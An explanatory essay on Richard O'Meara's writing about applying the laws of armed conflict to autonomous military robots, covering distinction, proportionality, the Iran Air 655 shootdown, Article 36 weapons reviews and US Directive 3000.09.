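# Richard O'Meara on applying the laws of armed conflict to autonomous military robots

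## Who O'Meara is and the law he starts from

Richard M. O'Meara is a retired United States Army brigadier general, a military lawyer and a teacher of international law. Between about 2010 and 2018 he wrote and lectured on how governments should control robotic weapons, especially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. O'Meara starts with the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how states and armed groups may fight, whereas many writers on the subject start with the morality of letting a machine kill. He asks whether those rules, written for soldiers and commanders, can also govern machines.

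### Career and writings

O'Meara's career probably did much to shape his starting point. According to his curriculum vitae, he was an infantry officer in Vietnam and then spent more than thirty years in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch. In 1990 he advised American forces in Panama on international law. From 1996 to 2000, as assistant to the Judge Advocate General for Operations, he was the main adviser to the Army's top lawyer on a reserve force of 3,000 attorneys and paralegals. He also taught courses on the law of war in Chad, Cambodia, Rwanda, Iraq and nine other countries for the Defense Institute for International Legal Studies in Newport, Rhode Island. By the time he first published on robots, he had spent years explaining the law to people who might have to follow it in combat.

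O'Meara began working on military robots as a resident fellow at the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, part of the US Naval Academy, in 2009–2010. In 2010 the center held a conference on the ethics of new military technologies and reported its conclusions to the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps in an *Executive Summary and Command Brief* (2010). O'Meara gave a paper there on the "contemporary governance architecture" for military robotics, by which he means all the existing laws, policies, professional codes and watchdogs that bear on a technology. He uses the phrase throughout his later work.

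O'Meara's longest work on the legal question is *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), which he wrote with Marchant, Allenby and colleagues for a Columbia University law review. They wrote it as members of a consortium that the Stockdale Center had helped to found. Eleven people signed the article, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the philosopher Patrick Lin and a Navy arms-control lawyer, Jared Silberman. The article covers the history of military robots, the ethical objections, the patchwork of existing rules, the options for a new treaty, and "soft law", meaning standards with no legal force, such as codes of conduct. They call for a national and international debate before anyone deploys lethal autonomous robots.

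Who wrote which part of the article is mostly guesswork. The article credits an earlier book by the roboticist Arkin for its history of military robots and for its most hopeful passage, a list of reasons why robots may one day observe the laws of war better than human soldiers. O'Meara may well have drafted the part on existing rules, which uses his word "architecture", but the author note doesn't list who wrote what. The article's claims therefore belong to O'Meara and his co-authors together. Only his own chapter, book and conference paper, and the remarks that others reported from him, count as his alone. The distinction matters somewhat because readers could easily attribute Arkin's optimism to O'Meara, a cautious lawyer.

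Judging by the titles, the chapter "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Robotics Technologies: An Assessment" grew out of the same work as the 2010 conference paper. Lin, Abney and Bekey published it in *Robot Ethics* (MIT Press, 2012), though O'Meara's own list of works dates it to 2011.

On April 22, 2012, O'Meara spoke on a military robotics panel in Miami at the first We Robot conference on robots and the law. His paper's title in the program, the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), begins "The Intersection: The Rules of War" and ends "Some Cautions". The middle part reads "Unarmed, Remotely Operated, and Autonomous Robotics Systems", where "Unarmed" must be a slip for "unmanned", the word he uses in his own list.

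Iacovelli (2012) recorded O'Meara's remarks that day in *The Next Drones*, an account for the website OpEdNews. The account is one listener's notes, so its wording may not be exact. O'Meara said that hundreds of thousands of people are alive today because instructors taught weapons operators to comply with the law, though Iacovelli gives no basis for the number. He also said that the rules protect the soldiers of both sides. Yet he quoted Cicero's line that the laws are silent in time of war, and said that, from a selfish military point of view, he "doesn't want to fight fair." He explained that a general wants any weapon that might shorten a war or reduce casualties, because commanders owe it to families to bring their sons and daughters home.

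Together, the remarks imply that the law can restrain soldiers who have learned it, but that generals can't be counted on to turn down a useful weapon. That leaves the responsibility with the people who make decisions earlier, while a weapon is still in development, and O'Meara had a low opinion of what happens at that stage. Iacovelli reports that he told the panel he had often asked "who does your ethics?" and that the answer, in both the military and companies, was usually nobody. He wanted people "steeped in ethics", not 25-year-olds, to make targeting decisions. In 2018 he gave a talk at the Australian Defence College titled "Who Does Your Ethics?"

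Public argument over autonomous weapons intensified a few months after the Miami panel, when the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. *Out of the Loop*, by the military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher, describes it as a scathing critique that set off a lively and important debate. O'Meara's *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century* (2014) appeared during that debate. It covers five technologies in 123 pages: nanotechnology, robotics, cyberwar, human enhancement and non-lethal weapons. The two chapters closest to the legal question are the fifth, on contemporary governance, and the sixth, "Arms around the Problem", which offers suggestions for the future. The publisher prints praise from four scholars, Allenby, Lin, Lucas and Arkin, who had all co-written the 2011 article with O'Meara, so their endorsements are friendly.

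In the opening chapter, available on Perlego, O'Meara argues that innovation has changed in kind because almost anyone can take part in it, with few constraints and in unregulated spaces. He writes that a new technology is magic to the general who orders it and the politician who pays for it, and compares it to a genie offering wishes with a time limit. The shamans who released the genie could advise on the wishes, but they are busy with new bottles and have hardly thought about anyone's choices. O'Meara had made the same complaint in Miami.

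### The law of armed conflict

Lawyers also call this body of rules international humanitarian law. It governs conduct once fighting has begun and applies equally to both sides, whoever started it. A separate branch of international law covers whether a state was right to go to war.

Part of the law of armed conflict is written down in treaties. O'Meara and his co-authors list, among others, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons and the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. They found no treaty, as of 2011, that dealt specifically with military robots, but some old rules come fairly close. A Hague convention of 1907, for example, limits a weapon that kills with no one watching. It forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within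 an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and joining a major one usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which endorses the text and signals an intention to join. The state then ratifies it, which makes it binding. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. When the 2011 article appeared, the United States, China and Russia had not joined the anti-personnel mine treaty, so it did not bind them.

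Customary law consists of rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires them to, and it binds states even if they have signed no treaty. Both the practice and the belief are necessary, so a practice that states follow from habit or courtesy creates no law. Schmitt (2013), who taught international law at the US Naval War College, gives the example of biological weapons, which customary law makes unlawful in themselves, even against enemy troops. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but someone can use it unlawfully by shooting a civilian. Schmitt complains that arguments about armed drones have repeatedly confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones, and anyone who asks whether autonomous weapons are "legal" could make the same mistake.

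The weakness of customary law is its lack of a single authoritative text. Lawyers have to piece it together from military manuals, official statements and what armies do, and governments can disagree about what it contains.

Additional Protocol I is the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. It contains detailed rules for protecting civilians, and its Article 36 requires states to check the legality of new weapons. The United States signed the Protocol but has never ratified it. Iacovelli notes that George Aldrich, who led the American delegation at the conference that adopted it, criticized President Reagan for not submitting it for ratification.

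O'Meara and his co-authors get two facts about the Protocol wrong. Their main text dates it to 1997, although their footnote gives the correct date, 8 June 1977, and they write that the United States is "not a signatory". The second mistake does not change their legal conclusion, because a state that has signed without ratifying is still not a party. But it gives the impression that the United States had no part in a text that its diplomats negotiated and its government signed.

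The United States is therefore bound only by the parts of the Protocol that are also customary law. The Miami panelists went further, holding, by Iacovelli's account, that the Protocol's rules bind the United States because they are customary law for all states. That is too sweeping as a general statement, because custom forms rule by rule, and a treaty of more than a hundred articles does not become custom as a whole. The 2011 article more carefully states that a treaty the United States has not joined does not bind it, except where a requirement has become custom.

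In practice, the gap is narrow for the central principles. O'Meara and his co-authors identify five that the United States "acknowledges and generally honors": the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, military necessity, proportionality, distinction (which they call discrimination) and command responsibility. In March 2010 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said publicly that the government adhered to distinction and proportionality in its operations, including those with unmanned aircraft. An American robot would have to meet those two standards whatever the Senate does about the Protocol. The duty to review new weapons is harder to base on customary law.

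### Degrees of autonomy

In the 2011 article, O'Meara and his co-authors use the term "lethal autonomous robot" for a robotic weapon that can exert lethal force without human control or intervention. They apply the word "autonomy" to a particular function of a machine. A cargo robot that finds its own route is autonomous but not lethal. The Predator drone of that period carried missiles, but a human operator controlled each strike.

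Other weapons already went further in 2011. The Phalanx, a gun system that protects Navy ships at close range, can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at a target, then assess whether the target has been destroyed, all without human action. The CAPTOR sea mine contains a torpedo and launches it at a submarine on its own. The co-authors write that a human is still in charge of and responsible for such weapons' use of lethal force, but does not directly supervise it.

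Aegis, the computer system that controls fire on many Navy ships, shows several degrees of autonomy in one machine. It has four settings, which the co-authors take from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*:

| Aegis setting | Division of work between crew and system |
|---|---|
| Semiautomatic | Humans keep control of the decision to fire |
| Automatic special | Humans set the priorities and the system works out how to carry them out |
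| Automatic | Humans stay in the loop, but the system works without their input |
| Casualty | The system takes whatever action its program selects to save the ship |

All four rows describe the same ship. A captain can turn the autonomy up when missiles are coming in and down again when they have stopped, so it would be hard to tell whether a legal rule about "autonomous weapons" as a class of object covers Aegis. A rule about how people use the system would avoid this problem. Once the crew has laid a CAPTOR mine and sailed away, however, nobody is there to turn its autonomy down, and this is the kind of situation the diplomats of 1907 had in mind.

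O'Meara and his co-authors write of lethal autonomous robots as something still to come, although the Phalanx, the CAPTOR and Aegis in its higher settings already qualify if the term covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is most likely because they describe the lethal function as programmed to identify, verify and eliminate a *human* target. A robot that hunts people in a town has to tell fighters from bystanders, which is far harder than the Phalanx's task of firing at incoming missiles and aircraft, usually over open water.

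They expected armies to take that step anyway, for two practical reasons. A robot that depends on a radio link is useless when the enemy jams it, and humans make decisions slowly compared with the machines. They also doubted that anyone could define precisely what counts as a robot. For example, it is unclear whether the term covers a "smart" land mine that lies inert until it senses the right trigger, a bomb that glides over a battlefield until it finds an enemy vehicle, or a swarm of insect-sized machines that are each too simple to count as a robot. They concluded that the intent behind such a system matters more than its hardware, and that regulating the hardware may be ineffective. That conclusion suits a lawyer who starts from the law of armed conflict, since most of that law concerns what people do with weapons.

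By 2026 military writers no longer treat the step as hypothetical. In *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, a paper for a US Army staff college symposium, Bain (2026) counts autonomous weapon systems among the weapons of present-day engagements and describes a growing ability to deliver lethal force through them with little or possibly no human interaction.

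## Necessity, distinction and proportionality applied to robots

O'Meara and his co-authors list five principles. Four govern the attack itself, and the fifth, command responsibility, concerns the superiors who answer for it afterwards. The four require very different things of a machine. A robot can satisfy the ban on unnecessary suffering without any judgment, because engineers settle the matter when they choose its ammunition, but proportionality requires somebody to know what the battle is for.

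### Unnecessary suffering

The law forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, takes this to mean suffering that serves no military purpose. The ban protects combatants, since other rules already forbid attacks on civilians. O'Meara and his co-authors call such weapons design-dependent because anyone can reasonably foresee their effects when they leave the laboratory, whatever the user intends.

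In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that promotes the law of armed conflict, proposed a way to measure this. Its SIrUS criteria (the letters come from "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering") would ban a weapon whose use results in any of the following:

- a specific disease, abnormal physiological state, permanent disability or disfigurement
- field mortality above 25 percent or hospital mortality above 5 percent
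- Grade 3 wounds on the Red Cross scale
- effects for which doctors have no well-recognized and proven treatment

The United States rejected the criteria, as other countries generally did, but they kept the principle. O'Meara and his co-authors say the criteria were rejected because the test is purely medical and leaves out military necessity. That makes it a poor fit for a rule about *unnecessary* suffering. A large bomb may kill well over a quarter of the soldiers in a bunker, and so fail the test, even if destroying the bunker ends the battle.

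Autonomy hardly bears on the rule against unnecessary suffering. Schmitt points out that the rule concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, not how the weapon came to fire. If a robot drops bombs whose fragments surgeons can't find, the fragments make the system unlawful, as they would a piloted aircraft. So it is odd that O'Meara and his co-authors call unnecessary suffering the most effective argument for restricting lethal robots under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. They admit in a footnote that some roboticists think robots particularly unlikely to cause it.

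Two further bans apply to weapons themselves. They cover weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target and weapons whose effects nobody can control, such as a contagion that spreads beyond the soldiers it infects. Unless one of these bans or a treaty prohibits a weapon, its legality depends on how people use it, as with a rifle. Schmitt cites the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Firing them toward cities was unlawful, even though the cities contained military targets, because the missiles could not reliably hit those targets.

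A robot that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can therefore still be a lawful weapon. A commander could send it against a tank formation in remote desert, or against warships far from any shipping route, if its range or programming keeps it there. But a robot built to hunt people in cities must be able to tell soldiers from civilians, or it is unlawful by design. The standard also rises as technology improves. According to Schmitt, many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today.

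### Military necessity

Military necessity permits force that is indispensable for making the enemy submit quickly, with the least loss of life and resources, so long as no other rule forbids it. The assumption is that a long war causes more suffering on all sides than a short one. O'Meara and his co-authors conclude that nobody can judge whether a technology is necessary without knowing what victory means and how to measure the enemy's submission.

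Suppose a robot finds an unguarded bridge behind an invading army. Destroying it may prolong the war if the government only wants the invaders to leave, since they need the bridge to get home. But if the government wants to capture the whole army, the bridge may be the best target in the province. The robot's cameras would show the same bridge in both cases. Counterinsurgency is harder still, because victory depends partly on what local people think. O'Meara and his co-authors cite P. W. Singer's worry that unmanned weapons could undermine such a campaign, since people may see them as a sign of weak commitment and machines can't form personal relationships with villagers.

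Schmitt denies that a robot has to pass a separate test of necessity. He sees necessity as a foundation of the whole body of law, already contained in its specific rules. An object counts as a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage, and a strike that harms civilians for no advantage is already disproportionate. He seems to be right about the law, and his reading spares programmers one calculation. But it doesn't answer the co-authors' point, because "advantage" also depends on what an army is trying to achieve. Weighing civilian deaths against a military gain therefore still requires the missing definition of victory.

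### Distinction

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to always tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. O'Meara and his co-authors write that the principle "goes to the heart of moral judgment".

In the years around their article, the debate consisted mostly of forecasts. They quote the robotics expert Noel Sharkey, who wrote in 2008 that no computer system could tell combatants from innocent people at close quarters. Against this they set out Ronald Arkin's reasons for thinking that robots may eventually do better than soldiers:

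- A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It can carry better sensors than human eyes and combine information from many sources faster.
- It feels no fear, anger or frustration.
- Its designers can free it from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe.
- It can watch the human soldiers beside it and report their violations, which might itself make them behave better.

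Human Rights Watch (2012) agreed with Sharkey and went further, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would inherently lack the human qualities, such as compassion, that restrain people from killing civilians. Better cameras couldn't supply these qualities, though they might resolve Sharkey's objection.

Schmitt, in his reply, wrote that emotion is as likely to cause atrocities as to prevent them, citing Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. He added that human pilots routinely fire at targets beyond visual range, where they cannot read intentions from a face. Seeing the target doesn't always help either. In 1994, American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Schmitt is less convincing on the abilities of machines. The sensors he describes measure shape, size, speed, propulsion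 and material, which help to recognize a tank but are poor guides to recognizing a farmer. He also conceded that no fully autonomous weapon of the kind in dispute had gone beyond the design stage.

That last point is out of date. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes the broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Wood, who studies military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues that critics have misread the principle, because it binds the people who attack and not their equipment. Most current autonomous weapons target objects such as tanks, ships, radars and missiles, and for them distinction largely means recognizing shapes and signals. An anti-tank weapon may still strike a bulldozer by mistake, so the commander has to find out whether there are any nearby. Wood also writes that machines can already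 match clothing to an enemy uniform, but his sources for this are a 2016 think-tank report and a 2020 law article. He gives no measured error rates from Ukraine or anywhere else, so his article is much stronger on what the law requires than on how well the machines perform.

Distinction is hardest to apply to people without uniforms. In his account of the 2012 Miami panel, Iacovelli asked what a programmer should do about Afghanistan, where a very high proportion of civilian men carried rifles. A rule that treats armed men as fighters would misclassify many of them, as well as hunters in the United States. Under the law, carrying a rifle isn't enough to make someone a target. In case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Wood proposes that the machine hold fire until an armed man does something hostile,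 such as pointing his rifle at friendly troops. Arkin's argument is strongest here, because a robot can wait for the first shot when a frightened soldier often can't.

A lookout, a man who directs mortar fire by mobile phone and a woman who carries supplies to a combat unit may all be taking a direct part in hostilities without touching a gun. Wood accepts that a conservative program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. An army using such a program would have to let many real enemies go, and the general O'Meara described in Miami, who wants every weapon that might shorten the war, may not accept that. Even an apparent threat with a gun may be harmless. O'Meara and his co-authors borrow a scenario from Singer in which a robot sentry shoots a bartender for making a handgun gesture at a customer to frighten away his hiccups.

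Surrender looks easier, since the person surrendering has to make it clear. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands or a white flag, and Wood writes that some existing autonomous platforms can already recognize such signals. In the 1991 Gulf War, several Iraqis on Faylaka Island surrendered to a Pioneer drone, waving makeshift white flags as it checked the damage from a battleship's guns. The drone was unarmed, and people on the ship had to decide whether to shell the men again. O'Meara and his co-authors imagine a robot less than three feet tall that soldiers throw through a window and that fires in all directions. If nobody has programmed it to recognize a white flag, the people inside have no way to surrender.

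A badly wounded man may be unable to signal anything, but the law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of action. Wood stresses that this depends on what the attacker can reasonably find out. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded enemy scream and a pilot overhead can't, so the infantryman has the greater duty. If the same standard applies to robots, an army could lighten its duties by buying machines with poor sensors. The duty to take precautions partly prevents this. Schmitt holds that an army may not use an autonomous weapon on its own if using other sensors is feasible and would measurably improve identification.

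### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian Airbus airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Arkin's list and Schmitt's reply cite the case as evidence of human error, and so did Wagner, a speaker on the Miami panel. Iacovelli, apparently repeating Wagner, adds that an F-14 has a wingspan of 64 feet and the Airbus one of 147, so a drone that had learned to check its target might have told them apart.

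The ship's sensors could not have made that comparison. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had advertised the ship's Aegis system as able to identify an aircraft's type. People still had to judge that themselves. A camera would not have helped much, since the airliner was about nine miles away when the captain decided to fire and visibility was eight to ten miles. A computer with the same inputs could not have measured the aircraft's wingspan.

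A robot would have had the correct altitude. The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily from takeoff, inside its assigned air corridor, and sent the transponder code that the control tower had given it. Yet a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, though his own screen must have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defense passed the reports on without checking his own display. A Navy medical team thought that scenario fulfillment could explain the sailor's mistake. A single military transponder signal, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground, had already persuaded the crew that they faced an F-14. The crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than a minute to decide.

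The computer may also have contributed. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. But Aegis had by then given that number to a US Navy jet, which was descending at that speed.

A machine that read the altitude of the right aircraft would have avoided the most glaring error. It is much less certain that it would have held its fire, and the admirals and generals who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft had left an airfield that the Iranian military also used, was heading for the ship and ignored repeated warnings. A robot programmed to treat such an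 aircraft as hostile might have fired too. Arkin's best argument doesn't apply here, because a ship's defenses protect a crew and can't wait to be hit.

### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. In Schmitt's example, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen has not broken the rule, as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

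An example with invented numbers shows why a count of civilians isn't enough to decide whether an attack is proportionate. A robot's software predicts that attacking either of two targets would kill four civilians. One target is a lone sentry at a depot far behind the front. Killing him gains almost nothing, so four deaths are very likely excessive. The other is a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles, and while it works no helicopter can evacuate 200 surrounded soldiers. Many commanders would probably accept four civilian deaths to destroy it. If the last helicopter gets away at four o'clock, then five minutes later the radar looks the same and the four civilians are still beside it, but most of the advantage of destroying it has gone.

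O'Meara and his co-authors quote the philosopher Robert Sparrow's view that such decisions are "extremely complex and context dependent" and that machines are unlikely to make them reliably for the foreseeable future. They leave open whether robots differ enough from existing weapons for this unreliability to rule robots out. Human Rights Watch has since repeated that autonomous weapons would lack the human judgment needed to weigh proportionality.

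Schmitt partly agrees with this. He argues that software can estimate civilian harm, because American forces already use a largely scientific procedure for it. The procedure takes account of a weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. The result determines how senior an officer must approve an attack, not whether the attack is proportionate. Schmitt doubts that machines will soon be able to make robust assessments of military advantage, but he argues that they needn't, because a commander can set limits beforehand. For example, a human could decide that destroying a tank justifies at most a certain level of civilian harm, choose a very conservative figure and program it in. The software might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank is heading toward or away from the front.

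In the invented example, the commander would set a limit of zero for sentries and four for the radar, and the second limit would expire at four o'clock. That works if the evacuation runs to schedule, but if it ends at three, someone has to contact the robot and change the limit. Schmitt requires that operators be able to adjust the limits as the situation changes, but O'Meara and his co-authors expected armies to want autonomy partly because the enemy can jam the radio link. The reply to Sparrow is therefore weakest in the conditions that make an autonomous weapon attractive. A cautious commander could shorten the time limit, but then the robot would often do nothing.

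Wood compares robots with bombs rather than with human judgment. He imagines a city building that houses an enemy command center and five to ten civilian workers, and supposes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb because the law requires the least harmful means.

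The obvious objection is that the drone picks out civilians and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense. In his view, the commander has aimed at a command center in both cases, and the drone executes a process, as a guided missile does. He acknowledges that a core part of his legal argument is controversial. Fewer deaths are a strong point in the drone's favor, but the argument works only because the building is the target and its walls confine the drone. If the same drone were released in the surrounding streets, there would be no command center to aim at, only people it might misidentify. It might also fail Schmitt's test for lawful design, since a weapon intended for use against people in cities must be able to tell a janitor from a soldier.

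## Weapons reviews before use and responsibility afterwards

Much of what a robot does in battle depends on choices people made years earlier, when they designed, tested and bought it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I regulates those choices. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also applies in peacetime and covers imported weapons as well as those a state makes itself. A buyer can't simply accept the seller's word that a weapon is legal.

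### Whether the duty binds the United States

Article 36 does not bind the United States as a treaty rule, but O'Meara and his co-authors argue that it could still set the international standard for appropriate conduct, to the extent that its requirements are reasonable for any state that fields new technology.

The Miami panel's broader claim, that the Protocol binds the United States as customary law, is probably wrong for Article 36. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that more than 170 states have joined the Protocol, yet fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. That figure comes from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, and secrecy may hide some reviews, but even if the true number were twice as high, most of the states bound by the treaty would not be reviewing weapons. The behavior of states outside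 the treaty is better evidence of a custom, and Buchan finds that only two of them, Israel and the United States, review weapons. Israel praises reviews without calling them obligatory. The United States has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law."

Buchan finds a firmer basis in Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified. The article requires states to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and he thinks they can't do so without checking a weapon before they field it. This duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36, because it would begin shortly before deployment rather than during research and wouldn't require the reviewer to consider human rights law or environmental law.

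The United States has reviewed weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. The Judge Advocate General of the service that wants the weapon carries out the review, so O'Meara, who advised the Army's Judge Advocate General in the late 1990s, probably knew the system well. The United States conducts these reviews even though it is outside the treaty and most members apparently don't conduct them. That gives some support to the 2011 article's modest claim, but American reviews are a matter of policy, and a later government could weaken them without breaking any rule it recognizes.

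### How a review works

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the procedure in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). Buchan offers a useful test case, an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and attacks targets according to preprogrammed criteria.

The developer first gives the reviewer a full technical description of the vehicle, including what it is meant to attack and how it injures. The reviewer can be one official or a committee. Either way, the ICRC wants doctors, engineers and environmental experts to contribute, since a lawyer alone could not interpret much of the evidence.

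The reviewer then establishes the vehicle's normal or expected use. The reviewer doesn't need to imagine every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. The reviewer also has to look at the planned tactics and rules of engagement, because it matters a great deal whether the army wants the vehicle to patrol a fenced border or clear apartment blocks.

The ICRC also asks for test data on the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, the wounds it causes and the likely death rate among its victims. Doctors already know what machine-gun bullets do, so the targeting data would be the difficult part here. In Buchan's example, the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather.

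The reviewer compares these facts with the law, starting with bans on particular weapons. A ban on expanding bullets, for instance, would limit the types of ammunition the vehicle could use. The reviewer then considers the general rules on unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons, proportionality and the environment.

If no rule covers the weapon, the ICRC adds the Martens clause to the review. This provision from 1899 protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A reviewer who treated the clause as a separate test might reject a robot because the public finds killing by machine abhorrent. Buchan replies that states have not accepted such a test, and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules.

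Finally, the reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, ask for changes or approve it with conditions. The reviewer might approve Buchan's vehicle only for slow travel over firm ground in clear weather, and the army would write those limits into its operating procedures. If the reviewer finds the weapon unlawful, the project should stop. The ICRC recommends reviewing a weapon at the design stage, again as a prototype and in any case before the state signs a production contract, partly to avoid wasting money on an illegal weapon.

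### Where autonomy strains a review

A reviewer can test in a laboratory whether a bullet expands, but not whether a future attack on a particular village will be proportionate. The soldier who fires an ordinary weapon judges this at the time, whereas an autonomous weapon may have nobody nearby to notice that it has started to rain. A rule restricting the weather in which an autonomous vehicle may be used is therefore of little use unless the vehicle can detect the rain and stop, or its commander can recall it.

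Test results are also harder to interpret. Buchan notes that developers can't always explain why a modern AI system acts as it does, so a good record in tests may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may not include conditions the system will encounter in war. An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Buchan says the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer on these points. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defense, to predictable surroundings or to direct human control, or refuse to approve it.

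O'Meara and his co-authors recognized part of this problem in 2011. They wrote that teams produce programs with millions of lines of code, that no team member knows the whole program, and that its parts may interact in untested ways. They mentioned a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun that accidentally killed several South African soldiers. They also argued that if designers could predict well enough what a robot should do, they would program it to do that and wouldn't need it to learn.

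Learning also makes it unclear when a review is finished. The ICRC calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon or when new evidence emerges about its performance. Australia's 2024 guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons over their whole life. Buchan thinks this goes too far and would require a new review only after a material change, such as allowing defensive software to pursue attackers into their own networks, but not after a minor one like making a drone lighter to save fuel.

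Buchan's test suits occasional upgrades, but it could miss gradual change. Suppose a weekly update alters the vehicle's decision in one case out of a thousand. No single update looks material, but after a year the vehicle could be deciding up to 5 percent of cases differently from the version the reviewer approved. To avoid this, an army could repeat the original tests after each update and prevent the vehicle from learning in the field. That would be cheaper than a full legal review every week, and the test results would show when a full review was due.

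Outsiders can rarely check these reviews because states tend to keep them secret. The Protocol does not oblige states to publish the findings, although other members may ask about the procedure. The United States was relatively open. According to the ICRC guide, most American review reports were unclassified and available on request. Iacovelli, however, writes that the government would not even confirm that it had documents related to its duty under Article 36. His example is a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union over drone strikes, in which the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any relevant records. But the union had asked mainly about the legal basis for the strikes and the choice of targets, which a weapons review does not settle.

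### Directive 3000.09

The United States also requires a review for autonomous weapons that most other weapons do not need. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012, the year after the article by O'Meara and his co-authors, and revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If machine learning changes how a system operates, the department must test it again.

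Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the directive, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research, Breaking Defense reported. Article 36, by contrast, applies as soon as a state begins to study a weapon. It is hard to tell how often the directive's senior review takes place. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. In August 2023 another official said that the process had started but that the details were classified.

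On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive by September 3, within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force in December 2026. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive after the update, but that review covers the policy and would not by itself require any weapon to be retested.

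A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary of defense about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would limit them if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated rather than completely rewritten.

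CSIS would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap in American legal reviews, which cover weapons and weapon systems but not other "means" of warfare. Buchan discusses Lavender, an Israeli program that marks suspected members of armed groups as potential bombing targets. Officers make the final decision, but Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a review because the program directly affects Israel's ability to attack. An American equivalent might go unreviewed if lawyers decided it was not an integral part of any weapon.

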